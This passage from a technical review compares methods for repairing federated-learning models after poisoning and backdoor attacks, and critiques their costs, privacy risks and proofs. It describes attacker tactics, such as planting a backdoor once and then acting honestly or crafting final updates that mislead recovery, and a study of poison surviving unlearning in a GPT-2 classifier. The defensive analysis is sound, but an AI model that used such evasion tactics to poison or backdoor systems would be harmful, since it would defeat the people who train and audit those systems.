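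Negating the first layer's weights disrupts the later layers, which depend on its outputs. For example, a ReLU unit whose only weight is 2 outputs 6 for an input of 3. When the weight is negated, the weighted input becomes −6 and the unit outputs 0. The later layers then receive signals they were never trained on, and the error rises sharply. But the first layer still retains what it learned. A filter that responded to dark-to-light edges now responds to light-to-dark ones, which is nearly as useful, so the network can recover faster than it could from random weights.

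Khalil and colleagues also explain why ordinary fine-tuning forgets so slowly. Let the "gap" be the difference between the model's loss on the retained data and its loss on the removed data. For gradient descent without random noise, they prove that the training time t needed to change the gap satisfies

t ≥ (change in the gap)² / (L² · fall in loss on the retained data)

L is the fastest rate at which the gap can change as the parameters move. A fully trained model's loss on the retained data can barely fall any further, so the lower bound on t is large. Negation raises the loss, which reduces the bound. If the loss can fall by 2 instead of 0.01, the minimum time is 200 times shorter, other things being equal. The model may still take much longer than this minimum to forget.

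A backdoor test used photographs of objects from Caltech-101 and ten clients, one of which had put a trigger on 80% of its images. After NoT, the model matched the labels in that client's data 15.6% of the time, compared with 15.7% after retraining and 23.2% after fine-tuning alone. A clean model also scores above zero, because a fifth of the client's images were unaltered. NoT saved only about a fifth of the communication and computation that retraining required.

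Romandini and colleagues wrote their own version of NoT and compared it with FedUP after backdoor attacks. Both removed the backdoor, but FedUP recovered in 1 to 3 rounds, while NoT took 5 to 15 when clients had similar data and 12 to 20 when they didn't. In several cases NoT also ended with lower accuracy. One would expect this because NoT disrupts honest and malicious learning alike. However, NoT doesn't use anything the attackers sent to choose which weights to change, so it needs to know who they are only to exclude them from later training.

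### FAUN

FAUN, which Zhao, Li and colleagues proposed in 2026, combines subtraction with further training. It uses an attacker's last ten updates to estimate a harmful direction, rather than subtracting everything the attacker sent, as Wu and colleagues do. It then amplifies that direction and repeatedly subtracts it from the model while the remaining clients train.

The server needs a small, clean, labelled dataset for this. Zhao, Li and colleagues don't report its size, which matters because fine-tuning might have been enough if the server had 1,000 representative MNIST images.

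In each elimination round, the server does the following:

1. For each flagged client i, it takes the average of the last ten updates, ḡᵢ.
2. It looks for a small extra change, δᵢ, that makes the client's average update as damaging as possible. Formally, δᵢ maximises the loss L(w − ḡᵢ − δ) on the clean dataset among all δ of length at most 1. The server approximates it with 30 small steps in the direction of rising loss.
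3. It averages ḡᵢ + δᵢ over all flagged clients to get g*.
4. It collects new updates from the remaining clients and changes the model:

w ← w − η · A(remaining clients' updates) − λ · g*

λ is 1 for the first ten rounds and 0 after that, when training continues normally. The whole recovery takes 50 rounds, compared with 200 for the original training.

The printed formulas don't quite match the method Zhao, Li and colleagues describe. They define an update as a gradient, and a model moves against a gradient. Subtracting g* would therefore repeat the attack instead of undoing it, and would move the model towards the point where step 2 found the highest loss. In the one-parameter example, C's updates average +36 and the model stands at −6. Ignoring δ and the honest clients' step, the printed formula gives −42, which is further from the honest clients' best value of 10. Adding g* would at least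 move w in the right direction.

This may be only a mix-up between gradients and model changes, which have opposite signs. If the attackers' stored updates were model changes, subtracting g* in step 4 would be correct and the signs in step 2 would be wrong. But if the code follows the printed formulas, FAUN would work more like NoT, disrupting the model and letting honest training rebuild it. Testing a random direction of the same length would help show whether FAUN works because of the attackers' updates.

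The results are good, whatever the mechanism. Zhao, Li and colleagues ran tests with 6 of 20 clients malicious, using two image datasets and AG News, a set of news articles on four topics. The backdoor trigger in AG News was a rare word. The table shows accuracy after the Trim attack and the attack success rate after the backdoor attack.

| Dataset | Trim, accuracy: poisoned | FAUN | Retraining | Backdoor, attack success: poisoned | FAUN | Retraining |
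|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 70.4% | 96.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 31.3% | 82.2% | 84.5% | 88.2% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| AG News | 56.8% | 89.4% | 90.3% | 44.2% | 2.7% | 0.7% |

After the backdoor attack, FAUN's ordinary accuracy was within half a percentage point of that achieved by retraining on all three datasets. It was also faster and more accurate than FedRecover, FedEraser and Crab in the same tests.

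The elimination rounds seem to matter mainly for removing the backdoor. Two rounds brought the attack success rate below 10%, and eight brought it below 1%. Accuracy rose only slowly with more elimination rounds, and Zhao, Li and colleagues attribute its recovery mostly to the normal training that follows. After an untargeted attack, the remaining clients might therefore restore much of the accuracy through normal training, without FAUN.

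### Attackers who stop before they are flagged

FedUP uses one round of updates and FAUN uses ten, so both assume that the attackers' last updates are a good guide to the harm they did earlier.

One reason to expect this is that a backdoor can fade when the attacker stops reinforcing it. *FL-CLEANER* (2025), a defence paper, notes that attacks on clients with uneven data have a weakness, because later rounds easily overwrite the backdoor if the attacker's own data are unrepresentative. Romandini and colleagues also saw faster forgetting when the data were uneven. An attacker who wants the backdoor to last may therefore have to keep sending poisoned updates. Another reason is that some untargeted attacks push in the same direction round after round to evade defences, as *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) describes, and an average of ten updates should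 capture that direction well.

Other attackers do not need to keep attacking. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025) distinguishes attackers who poison many rounds from those who insert a backdoor in a single round by replacing the global model. According to *FL-CLEANER*, one unprotected round is also enough for an untargeted attack in many cases. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, most backdoors hardly faded when the remaining clients continued training without the attacker.

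Suppose an attacker plants a backdoor in round 100, behaves honestly from then on, and is detected in round 150. FedUP compares the models from round 150, when the attacker's model differs from the others only as any honest client's might. It would remove weights that have little to do with the backdoor, much like the random removal that worked poorly in FedUP's own tests. FAUN would average rounds 141 to 150 and so subtract honest learning. Its search for a more damaging direction wouldn't help, because that search uses clean data, on which the backdoor has no effect. Both methods would then depend on further training to remove the backdoor.

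Romandini and colleagues avoid this case by having the server detect attackers in a round when they are attacking. This is reasonable for detectors that check for suspicious updates during training. It fits less well with detectors that accumulate evidence over many rounds, and it doesn't fit those that trace attackers after the model is deployed.

The premise may fail even if the attackers never stop. In a label-flipping attack, honest and malicious clients train the model to give different labels to the same kind of image, so their updates keep conflicting. A backdoor trigger causes no such conflict, because honest clients have no triggered images. Once the model has fully learned the backdoor, it fits the attackers' data well, and their updates should shrink like everyone else's. FedUP still removed backdoors in its tests, so honest and malicious updates must have remained different enough.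 But those backdoors worked only 73% to 93% of the time, so further training could still have strengthened them.

An attacker that expects to be caught could also use its last updates to mislead the recovery. Against FedUP, it could send a final model that differs from the honest clients' models on the weights those clients need most, and the server would delete those weights. FedUP's minimum gap between recoveries limits how often this can happen, but not how much damage it does each time.

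Attackers may change their methods as well. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* mentions malicious clients that leave and reconnect with a new strategy. Recent updates would then reveal only the latest attack, and a repair that works against one attack may not work against the next. *MUBox* (2025), a set of tests on centrally trained models, found that success at removing known poisoned data varied considerably with the type of attack and its settings. One method preserved accuracy with 2,500 mislabelled images but not with 5,000.

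The running sums that Wu and colleagues keep avoid the problem of a short memory, because they include round 100 as well as round 150. They require one stored vector per client, so a server using FedUP or FAUN could keep them too. But Wu and colleagues tested only an attacker who took part from the first round. If a client attacks once and then behaves honestly for hundreds of rounds, most of what the server subtracts will be useful learning, and it is unclear how much distillation could restore.

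## How much recovery saves, and who bears the cost

The main reason to use anything other than retraining is to save time and resources, but papers on recovery often treat these savings as a single quantity. Clients use computation and bandwidth, the server uses computation plus disk space for any stored history, and everyone waits for a safe model. A method can reduce one of these demands by increasing another, as FedRecover does when the server estimates updates that clients would otherwise compute.

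A server that keeps history also needs storage for it in every training run, whether or not anyone attacks, while retraining requires no extra resources until an attack happens.

### Formulas for four methods

Suppose n clients train for T rounds and the detector flags m of them. Jiang and colleagues compare the methods in a table of formulas, which needs two corrections. It charges retraining for storing every client's update from every round, the same as FedRecover, although retraining uses no stored updates at all. It also ignores FedEraser's shorter local training. With both corrections, the costs are:

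| Method | Rounds in which clients communicate | Client computation, in rounds of full local training | Stored updates | Extra server computation during recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | T | T | 0 | None |
| FedEraser | T/Δt | r · T/Δt | n · T/Δt | Rescaling each new update |
| FedRecover | E = T_w + T_f + (T − T_w − T_f)/T_c | E | n · T | (n − m) · (T − E) estimates |
| Crab | λT − j | λT − j | λ · δ · n · T | Choosing the rollback point, rescaling each new update |

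For FedEraser, Δt is the interval between stored rounds and r is the fraction of local training that clients repeat. For FedRecover, T_w is the number of warm-up rounds, T_f is the number of final rounds, and corrections happen every T_c rounds. FedRecover's formula excludes the extra updates that abnormality fixing triggers. For Crab, λ is the fraction of rounds stored, δ is the fraction of clients stored in each of those rounds, and j is the position of the rollback point among the stored rounds.

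The next table applies each method's default settings to 100 clients, for a long run and a short one.

| Method | 2,000 rounds: communication / computation | Stored updates | 40 rounds: communication / computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 2,000 / 2,000 | 0 | 40 / 40 |
| FedEraser | 1,000 / 500 | 100,000 | 20 / 10 |
| FedRecover | 222 / 222 | 200,000 | 26 / 26 |
| Crab, before subtracting j | 1,200 / 1,200 | 84,000 | 24 / 24 |

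Over many rounds, FedRecover requires by far the least work from clients, but it needs the most storage. Over few rounds, it requires more client work than FedEraser or Crab, because warm-up and final tuning take up most of the rounds. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, these two stages alone took 25 of the 40 rounds, so FedRecover had little chance to reduce client work.

Crab's rollback helped only slightly there. The server restarted from somewhere around rounds 5 to 7 when few clients were malicious, and from round 2 or 3 when half were.

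### What the server computes

Cao and colleagues give the computational complexity of one FedRecover estimate as O(M²s), where M is the number of parameters and s is the number of recorded pairs. For a model with a million parameters and two pairs, that would be about two trillion operations per estimate. Recovery from their MNIST attacks takes about 142,000 estimates, which for a model of that size would total about 280 quadrillion operations.

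The published algorithm needs much less computation than that because it only multiplies and adds a few vectors of length M, without building the full M-by-M matrix. This takes roughly 20 multiplications per parameter, or 20 million per estimate for a model with one million parameters. The computation grows in proportion to M, so a larger model should not make the estimates impractical.

The server also has to read the history from disk. A single hard disk that reads 200 MB per second would take almost six days to read 100 TB. A data centre could spread the data over 100 disks and read it in about an hour and a half.

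### How much history the server stores

The figure of 100 TB comes from an example by Cao and colleagues. A million clients each take part in 100 rounds on average and train ResNet-20, a small image network with about 270,000 parameters. At four bytes per parameter, one update takes up about 1 MB:

1,000,000 clients × 100 rounds × 1 MB = 100 TB

In their own experiments, the history never exceeded 200 GB.

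The stored history grows in proportion to the size of each update. For a model with a billion parameters, each update would take 4 GB and the whole history 400 petabytes (400,000 TB). Clients can send smaller updates by training only an adapter, a small set of added parameters, and leaving the rest of the model fixed. A million-parameter adapter would reduce the history to 400 TB.

| What clients train | One update | FedRecover | FedEraser | Crab | FAUN | Subtraction |
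|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 1 MB | 100 TB | 50 TB | 42 TB | 10 TB | 1 TB |
| Full model, 1 billion parameters | 4 GB | 400 PB | 200 PB | 168 PB | 40 PB | 4 PB |
| Adapter, 1 million parameters | 4 MB | 400 TB | 200 TB | 168 TB | 40 TB | 4 TB |

These figures leave out the saved global models, which add little when there are so many clients. FAUN uses only the flagged clients' last ten updates, but the server has to keep the last ten from every client because the detector could flag any of them. Subtraction needs one running sum per client.

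Crab's selective storage needs 58% less space than FedRecover. This is a useful saving, but it matters much less than the number of clients or the size of the update. Twenty hospitals that train the full billion-parameter model for 200 rounds would have only 16 TB of history to store, even if they kept all of it.

### Why FedRecover was slower than retraining

In two later simulations, FedRecover took longer than the retraining it was meant to avoid. Jiang and colleagues report the time for each recovery round, in seconds:

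| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 1.47 | 7.25 | 12.14 |
| FedEraser | 1.56 | 5.51 | 12.06 |
| FedRecover | 2.67 | 8.93 | 15.14 |
| Crab | 0.68 | 4.68 | 11.64 |

FedEraser saved almost nothing on two of the datasets, but Jiang and colleagues ran it with a stored update for every round, which removed half of its usual advantage. Per round, Crab took less than half as long as retraining on MNIST but 96% as long on CIFAR-10, which is odd because it used the same share of clients in both cases.

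Zhao, Li and colleagues measured the whole recovery in their 2026 comparison on MNIST:

| Method | Trim: accuracy | Trim: membership inference | Trim: time | Backdoor: attack success | Backdoor: accuracy | Backdoor: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAUN | 96.3% | 51.9% | 124 s | 0.5% | 97.3% | 124 s |
| FedRecover | 92.7% | 58.2% | 790 s | 0.5% | 90.4% | 744 s |
| FedEraser | 95.3% | 69.3% | 490 s | 1.1% | 91.8% | 490 s |
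| Crab | 93.6% | 57.9% | 376 s | 0.8% | 93.7% | 338 s |
| Retraining | 97.8% | 48.3% | 406 s | 0.3% | 97.8% | 406 s |

FAUN does well on every measure, but its speed comes entirely from running for 50 rounds while the other methods ran for 200. Its rounds averaged about 2.5 seconds, compared with 2.0 for retraining, so retraining would have completed 61 rounds in the 124 seconds FAUN took. Zhao, Li and colleagues don't report the retrained model's accuracy at that point. It may already have passed 96.3%, because MNIST is an easy dataset and clients made five passes over their data in every round.

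The rivals also ran at the default settings from their own papers, without any tuning for this set-up. Even those defaults seem to have been applied only in part. At its defaults, FedEraser should take about a quarter as long as retraining, or about 100 seconds here, which is less than FAUN's 124. (Its accuracy at that speed is another matter.)

FedRecover's slowness is harder to explain. Each client held 3,000 images and made five passes over them per round, which takes thousands of times more arithmetic than estimating the client's update. Jiang and colleagues blame the L-BFGS calculation, but it should be a small part of the total. The code may have spent most of its time moving stored updates in and out of memory. Or many estimates may have crossed the abnormality threshold, so clients had to train anyway. Neither team reports how often this happened.

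### Network delay changes the ranking

A simulation runs every client on the same fast hardware and sends nothing over a network. It therefore leaves out the delays that FedRecover was designed to avoid. The timings from Zhao, Li and colleagues give a rough idea of how much this matters. Over 200 rounds, retraining needs clients in all 200, FAUN in 50 and FedRecover in 42. Adding a fixed wait for every round that involves clients gives these totals:

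| Wait per client round | Retraining | FedRecover | FAUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 406 s | 790 s | 124 s |
| 10 s | 2,406 s | 1,210 s | 624 s |
| 100 s | 20,406 s | 4,990 s | 5,124 s |

FedRecover overtakes retraining once the wait exceeds 2.4 seconds and overtakes FAUN at about 83 seconds. Waits of a few seconds are plausible on ordinary phones, and the wait could be much longer if phones train only while charging.

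The calculation favors FedRecover because it assumes that no estimate crosses the threshold. When one does, the server has to wait for that client. In Cao and colleagues' MNIST experiments, eight extra updates from each of the 80 remaining clients would add almost nothing to any one client's work. But if those 640 updates all fell in different rounds, the server would have to wait for at least one client in 862 rounds instead of 222, so the saving in time could be smaller than the 88% average saving in client work.

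FedEraser's measured speed also varies considerably between studies. Liu, Ma and colleagues found it roughly four times faster than retraining, but *PrivEraserVerify* (Goswami, Islam and Yeafi, 2026) reported that it was only 1.7 to 2.8 times faster. Some timings within the original paper are hard to reconcile too. On the Adult census data, FedEraser took 49.7 seconds when it used every second round but only 36.7 seconds in a separate experiment that used every round, though using more rounds should take longer.

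Tests on real phones, or on machines in several hospitals, would resolve much of this uncertainty. They would need to use models larger than MNIST classifiers and report client computation, traffic, server work and storage separately. It would also help to tune every method and measure how long each takes to reach the same accuracy, since running a method for a fixed number of rounds can make it look slow even if it stopped improving long before the last one.

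### Stored updates can expose private data

Clients join federated learning partly because their data stay with them, but the updates they send can reveal that data. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Unlearning with Certified Client Removal*, cite an attack called deep leakage from gradients. The attacker starts with a made-up image, computes the update it would produce, and adjusts the image until that update matches the real one. The attack can recover images pixel by pixel and text word by word.

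Inferring clients' private data from their updates generally works best when the updates come from small batches, which also suit FedRecover's formula best. A server that keeps every update gives an intruder many chances to try this. Cao and colleagues argue that storage adds no risk if the intruder was there from the start of training, because they could have copied the updates as they arrived. The extra risk comes from an intruder who breaks in later and gets the stored updates.

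Many systems avoid the problem with secure aggregation, which lets the server learn the sum of the updates but not the individual ones. Suppose client A's update is −8 and client B's is −12. They agree on a random number, say 5. A adds it and sends −3, while B subtracts it and sends −17. The server adds the two numbers it receives and gets the correct total, −20.

FedEraser, FedRecover, Crab, FedUP, FAUN and subtraction all need individual clients' updates or models, so none of them works with ordinary secure aggregation. Retraining works with it, and so does NoT, which only flips the signs of one layer's weights before further training. Ordinary secure aggregation also rules out the median, the trimmed mean and detectors that inspect each client's update, so a server that uses it needs some other way to find the attackers before it can recover the model.

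### Splitting the history between two servers

Starfish, a method by Liu, Ye and colleagues, keeps the history but hides it from any single server. Each client splits its update into two random-looking parts that add up to the original and sends one to each of two servers. The servers then run a version of FedRecover together without revealing their parts to each other. The clients' data stay private as long as the servers do not collude.

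Recovery with two servers takes a lot of time and communication. For a small MNIST model with 20 clients and 40 rounds of training, it took about an hour, after more than five hours of preparation that the servers can do in advance. The servers exchanged about 3.6 TB over a fast local network. Jiang and colleagues retrained a model at the same scale in about a minute in simulation.

Most of that time went into checking whether any estimate was abnormally large. In a single round, the check took about 150 times as long as computing the estimates. One server can easily compare two numbers it can see, but when neither server may see the numbers, the two must exchange a long series of messages to compare them.

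The privacy argument also depends on everyone following the protocol, which malicious clients do not. Clients compute the length of each of their updates, and the servers use these lengths to choose which rounds to replay. An attacker could influence that choice by reporting a false length.

### Moving the history to the clients

PDLRecover, the version of FedRecover without a central server, protects updates with secret sharing but moves storage and estimation from a data centre to the clients.

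A share is as large as the update it hides, and clients must keep the shares separate so that they can leave out the flagged clients later. For MNIST, Li, Wu and colleagues used ResNet50, a network with about 25 million parameters. One update is therefore about 100 MB, and at the scale of their tests each client would have to store

200 clients × 1,000 rounds × 100 MB = 20 TB

A central server running FedRecover would need 20 TB in total. Here every client needs that much, which adds up to 4 PB. Each client would also send about 20 GB of shares per round.

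Li, Wu and colleagues report that with ten malicious clients, recovery on HAR, the phone-sensor data, took 875 seconds and retraining took 1,235. Their overhead formula includes only the 81 exact rounds, as FedRecover's does. But in the other 919 rounds, every client has to compute an estimate from its shares and exchange the result. Clients train less but have to stay online throughout, so PDLRecover loses much of FedRecover's appeal for phones.

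The protection also doesn't cover the last 25 rounds of recovery, when clients exchange their updates without secret sharing. A single unprotected update may be enough for a leakage attack, so this gap undermines much of the privacy gained in the earlier rounds.

### Adding noise to the recovered model

PrivEraserVerify aims to make the recovered model hard to distinguish from one trained without the removed client. Every tenth round, the server checks how much the clients' updates vary and stores them if they vary enough. To remove a client, the server drops that client's updates and adds random noise to the others, with the most noise in the layers that vary most.

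On CIFAR-10, Goswami and colleagues report that adding noise lowered accuracy by 1.2% at the lowest of three noise levels, 2.9% at the middle one and 5.1% at the highest. Adding the same noise to every layer, as the earlier method FedRecovery does, lowered it by between 2.8% and 9.3%. PrivEraserVerify took 993 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 1,034 for FedEraser and 1,807 for retraining.

The noise protects against people who study the finished model, but it doesn't protect the stored history. The server keeps each client's original update and adds noise only during removal, so an intruder could read those updates at any time before then. The method also can't run under secure aggregation.

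It is also unclear what the experiments measured. In the printed algorithm, the server returns to the initial model and adds up the noisy stored updates, with no new training by clients. This plain replay fails after real attacks, and it should be almost instant. Liu, Ma and colleagues' replay of stored updates on CIFAR-10 took 0.13 seconds. A 993-second recovery must include work missing from the algorithm, probably some retraining by clients, and the burden on them is unknown.

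## What the guarantees prove

FedRecover and Crab both prove that the recovered model stays within some distance of a retrained one. A proof would be especially useful here because a server can't test for a trigger it has never seen. The value of these proofs depends on their assumptions and on whether a small distance between models means the attack is gone.

### FedRecover's theorem

Cao and colleagues define the gap between two models as the length of the difference between their parameters. They assume that every client's loss is strongly convex, with a curvature of at least μ in every direction, and smooth, with a curvature of at most L. They also assume that the server's estimate of a client's update is never off by more than M. The server must use FedAvg with a learning rate η of at most 1/L and no abnormality fixing, and the detector must have caught every attacker. Then, after t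 rounds,

gap ≤ qᵗ · (initial gap) + ηM · (1 − qᵗ) / (1 − q), where q = √(1 − ημ)

The proof compares FedRecover with retraining one round at a time. On a bowl-shaped loss, training moves both models towards the same minimum, so an exact round shrinks the gap between them to at most q times its previous size. An estimated round does the same but can add an error of up to ηM. Later rounds shrink these errors, and the sum of what remains is the second term.

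In the example with clients A and B, the average update is w − 10 and η is 0.5. Models at 4 and 6 therefore move to 7 and 8, halving the gap between them. If the estimates were off by as much as 1, each round could also add 0.5 to the gap. Two runs that started together could be 0.5 apart after one round, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three, and the gap could approach 1. The theorem gives a looser limit of 1.7.

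(One line of the printed proof wrongly squares the clients' weights, but the correct inequality leads to the same result.)

When ημ is small, the limit is about 2M/μ, so a flatter loss function allows a larger gap. The MNIST experiments used a learning rate of 0.0003 for 2,000 rounds. If μ were 0.1, the limit would be 20M, but the second term would reach only about 0.59M after 2,000 rounds. Coming within 1% of the limit would take about 300,000 rounds.

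The first term shrinks just as slowly. After 2,000 rounds, qᵗ is still about 0.97, so if FedRecover and retraining began from different random models, the bound would include about 97% of the initial difference between them. FedRecover starts from the stored initial model, so this difference is zero if retraining starts there too.

Cao and colleagues conclude that the gap falls exponentially as clients do more work. That follows only if the estimates are perfect (M = 0), which leaves only the first term of the bound. If both runs start from the same model, perfect estimates would leave no gap in any round, while imperfect estimates make the bound grow every round.

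The bound also doesn't depend on how often clients send exact updates, because the proof adds the estimation error even in exact rounds. Corrections could still help by making M smaller, but the theorem takes M as given. A server could roughly gauge M by also computing an estimate in each correction round and comparing it with the exact update.

### Why neural networks fall outside it

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks may not meet these assumptions. Strong convexity is the main difficulty. The loss (w² − 1)², for example, is not convex. It has two lowest points, at −1 and 1, with a peak between them at 0. Training from 0.01 leads to 1 and training from −0.01 leads to −1, so a gap of 0.02 grows to 2. A small error in an estimated update could push the recovered model over such a peak, and its distance from the model retrained from scratch would then no longer shrink by a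 factor below 1 each round.

The theorem also leaves out the median, the trimmed mean and abnormality fixing, although abnormality fixing greatly reduced FedRecover's error on MNIST. The theorem for UnlearnGuard by Wang, Ma and colleagues has the same form.

### Crab's theorem

Jiang and colleagues don't assume convexity. They need only a smooth loss and gradients that are unbiased and never longer than G, which is much closer to how neural networks behave. After r rounds of Crab and τ rounds of retraining, their bound is

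gap ≤ √( η · [ (F₀ − F*)(r + τ) + ½ · L · η² · G² · (r · Σσ² + τ) ] )

F₀ is the loss of the rolled-back model, F* is the lowest possible loss, and σ measures how much the stored lengths stretch the updates in each round.

The proof bounds how far the model moves from its starting point in each run and adds the two distances. This requires both runs to start from the same model, and Jiang and colleagues start "retraining" from Crab's rolled-back model. The retraining baseline therefore inherits whatever the attackers had done to the model by that point. The theorem would still hold if the rolled-back model contained a working backdoor that neither run removed.

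The bound grows with the number of rounds because the model can move further in a longer run. If the server rolls back to a later model, a completed recovery takes fewer rounds and usually starts from a lower loss, so the bound gets smaller even though the server has kept more of the poisoned training. Jiang and colleagues' statement that a later rollback often enlarges the bound is true only if r stays fixed.

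Their experiments show the danger of rolling back late. Test accuracy barely changed when the sensitivity threshold was raised from 0.1 (81.3%) to 0.3 (80.5%). At 0.9, it fluctuated and clearly fell, which they attribute to triggers the model had already learned.

The last step of the proof is also wrong as printed. It uses √a + √b ≤ √(a + b), which fails for a = 9 and b = 16, where the left side is 7 and the right side is 5. It also replaces τ² with τ. Correcting both mistakes gives a larger bound of the same kind. Crab's certificate therefore limits how far apart two runs can get when they start from the same, possibly poisoned, model.

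### The usual meaning of "certified"

In most work on unlearning, "certified" is a statement about probabilities. *Forgetting Any Data at Any Time* (2025), which deals with clients that hold different information about the same people, gives the standard definition. An unlearning method is ε-certified if, for every set S of possible models,

e^(−ε) ≤ P(unlearned model is in S) / P(retrained model is in S) ≤ e^ε

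A weaker version also allows a small extra probability, δ. Exact unlearning, as in FATS, is the case where ε is zero.

This definition would be useful against backdoors because it covers every set of models, including those that respond to an unknown trigger. If retraining produces a model with a certain backdoor 1% of the time, then with ε = 0.1, unlearning would produce one at most about 1.1% of the time. Neither FedRecover's theorem nor Crab's gives this kind of guarantee.

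Even if an unlearned model matches a retrained one, it isn't guaranteed to be clean. In *BadFU*, attackers raised a backdoor's success rate from 14.7% to 85.6% by triggering SIFU, a certified federated unlearning method.

Attackers can also increase the computation that certification requires. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes a "slow-down attack" by Marchant and colleagues on a method that tracks its approximation error and retrains when the error gets too large. The attackers design their poisoned data so that removing it causes a large error, which forces the server to retrain more often.

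### Restricting the model

Instead of assuming that the loss is bowl-shaped, the server can choose a model for which this is true. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Forgettable Federated Linear Learning with Certified Data Unlearning*, start from a pretrained network and replace it with a linear approximation. The new model's output is the pretrained network's output plus a correction that is proportional to the change in the parameters. With a squared-error loss and a penalty on large parameters, the curvature is the same everywhere, and a single Newton step leads to the lowest point:

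w′ = w − H⁻¹ · g

Here g is the gradient of the remaining clients' loss and H is its Hessian. In the one-parameter example, C left the model at −6, where A and B would send gradients of −14 and −18. Their average gives g = −16, and the curvature is H = 1, so the step moves the model to −6 + 16 = 10, where A and B would have settled without C. The result doesn't depend on how C moved the model to −6.

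The clients send g in the last round of training, so the server needs no stored history and no further work from them. The server would need their help to calculate H exactly, so it estimates H from its own data, which Jin and colleagues assume come from a trustworthy participant.

They prove a bound on the expected squared gap between this model and one that the remaining clients retrain from scratch. It has three parts: the noise left over from ordinary training, the noise in the server's calculation of the step, and the mismatch between the server's data and the clients'. The third is

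4 · ‖ΔG‖² / λ²

where ΔG is the difference between the curvature in the two sets of data and λ is the smallest curvature in the server's.

This printed term omits the size of g, which the proof replaces with a constant. After an attack, g may be large. In the example, if the server estimated a curvature of 0.8 instead of 1, the step from −6 would end at 14, which is 4 too high. If a mild attack had left the model at 9, the same mistake would take it to 10.25, which is only 0.25 too high.

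Jin and colleagues tested the method by poisoning all of one client's images with a patch. For the last three datasets in the table, they kept a large pretrained image model fixed and trained only a final linear layer. Each cell gives accuracy on ordinary images, followed by the attack success rate, averaged over three runs. The last column shows the results when the remaining clients continued training the poisoned model.

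| Dataset | Newton step | Retraining | Further training only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.1% / 7.2% | 96.3% / 3.1% | 96.2% / 15.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.4% / 7.3% | 86.6% / 4.6% | 86.5% / 5.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 65.2% / 17.8% | 65.1% / 12.3% | 64.7% / 12.8% |
| DomainNet (ten classes) | 89.7% / 7.6% | 89.7% / 8.9% | 89.6% / 13.4% |
| ImageNet (20 classes) | 93.1% / 6.1% | 93.1% / 5.5% | 93.2% / 5.5% |
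| Flowers | 95.3% / 6.0% | 97.1% / 12.5% | 97.3% / 23.5% |

The Newton step works well on most of these datasets and requires nothing from the clients. On CIFAR-10, however, it left a higher attack success rate than further training, which has no guarantee. The bound also assumes that all clients have similar data. When the mix of digits varied mildly between clients on MNIST, the attack success rate was 12.4% after the Newton step and 1.5% after retraining.

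The model is restricted to a linear correction, which can only adjust what the pretrained network already represents, so the method suits tasks for which a good pretrained network exists.

### Close parameters can hide a backdoor

Even a tight bound on the distance between two models doesn't show that a backdoor is gone. For example, a linear classifier can score each digit by multiplying every pixel's brightness by a weight and adding the results. Suppose its weight vector has a length of 100, and an attacker adds 1 to each of the weights that connect nine pixels in one corner to the digit 7. The vector moves by only 3 (the square root of 9), or 3% of its length. But a white square in that corner now adds 9 points to the score for 7, while ordinary digits, which leave the corner black, score the same as before.

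A distance bound could rule out a backdoor if the server also knew how strongly the scores respond to a change in the parameters. In this example, a model that separated the classes by more than 9 points would be safe. For deep networks, limits on that response tend to be too loose to rule out much.

The distance between two models' parameters can also exaggerate how much the models differ. If two hidden units in a network swap places along with all their connections, the parameters change but every output stays the same. For this reason, *Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing the models' outputs.

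Their own results show how misleading the usual tests can be. Their method, HF-KCU, approximates a correction like the Newton step above without building the Hessian. When they removed an ordinary client's data from a CIFAR-10 model, the parameters ended up within 3.2% of the retrained model's, and membership inference succeeded 49.9% of the time, against 50% after retraining. In a separate test, one of ten clients planted a backdoor:

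| Model | Accuracy | Attack success | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 72.7% | 84.4% | – |
| After HF-KCU | 72.6% | 71.4% | 4 s |
| Retrained | 72.6% | 9.6% | 1,868 s |

Mahdavi and colleagues suggest HF-KCU as a first line of defence while the server retrains. This defence is weak because the trigger still works 71% of the time. The published algorithm also relies on the removed client to compute the correction.

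Membership inference also provides little information about a model that generalises well. Jin and colleagues ran 27 such experiments and dropped the measure for that reason.

### Poison that survives unlearning

The most thorough evidence that unlearning can leave poison behind comes from centrally trained models. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), using a ResNet-18 image network trained on CIFAR-10 and a GPT-2 language model trained to classify film reviews. They poisoned between 1.5% and 2.5% of the training data. Each method received the complete list of poisoned examples and could use up to a tenth of the computation of the original training.

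No method matched retraining across all the attacks. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy after an untargeted attack and ten epochs (full passes over the data) of unlearning:

| Method | 1.5% poisoned | 2.5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 81.7% | 69.6% |
| Further training on clean data | 87.7% | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, which trains a student model from a teacher | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| Further training of the last layers only | 71.2% | 63.8% |
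| Restarting the last layers from random values | 49.9% | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent on the poisoned examples | 10% | 10% |
| Retraining | 89.2% | 89.2% |

Further training on clean data worked well on this model after the untargeted attack, but it usually failed against targeted attacks, even when ordinary accuracy stayed high. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to do worse on the poisoned examples, reduced this model to random guessing after the untargeted attack but weakened the targeted attack on ResNet-18. It didn't have a similar effect on GPT-2, so success on one task may not carry over to another.

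Pawelczyk and colleagues also devised a more sensitive alternative to membership inference. They add random noise to some training images. After unlearning, they compute how the model's error on each original image changes with each pixel, and check whether this pattern correlates with the recorded noise. A model that never saw the noise would show no correlation on average. Most of the eight methods looked successful under the standard membership test, but the new test found traces of the removed images after all of them.

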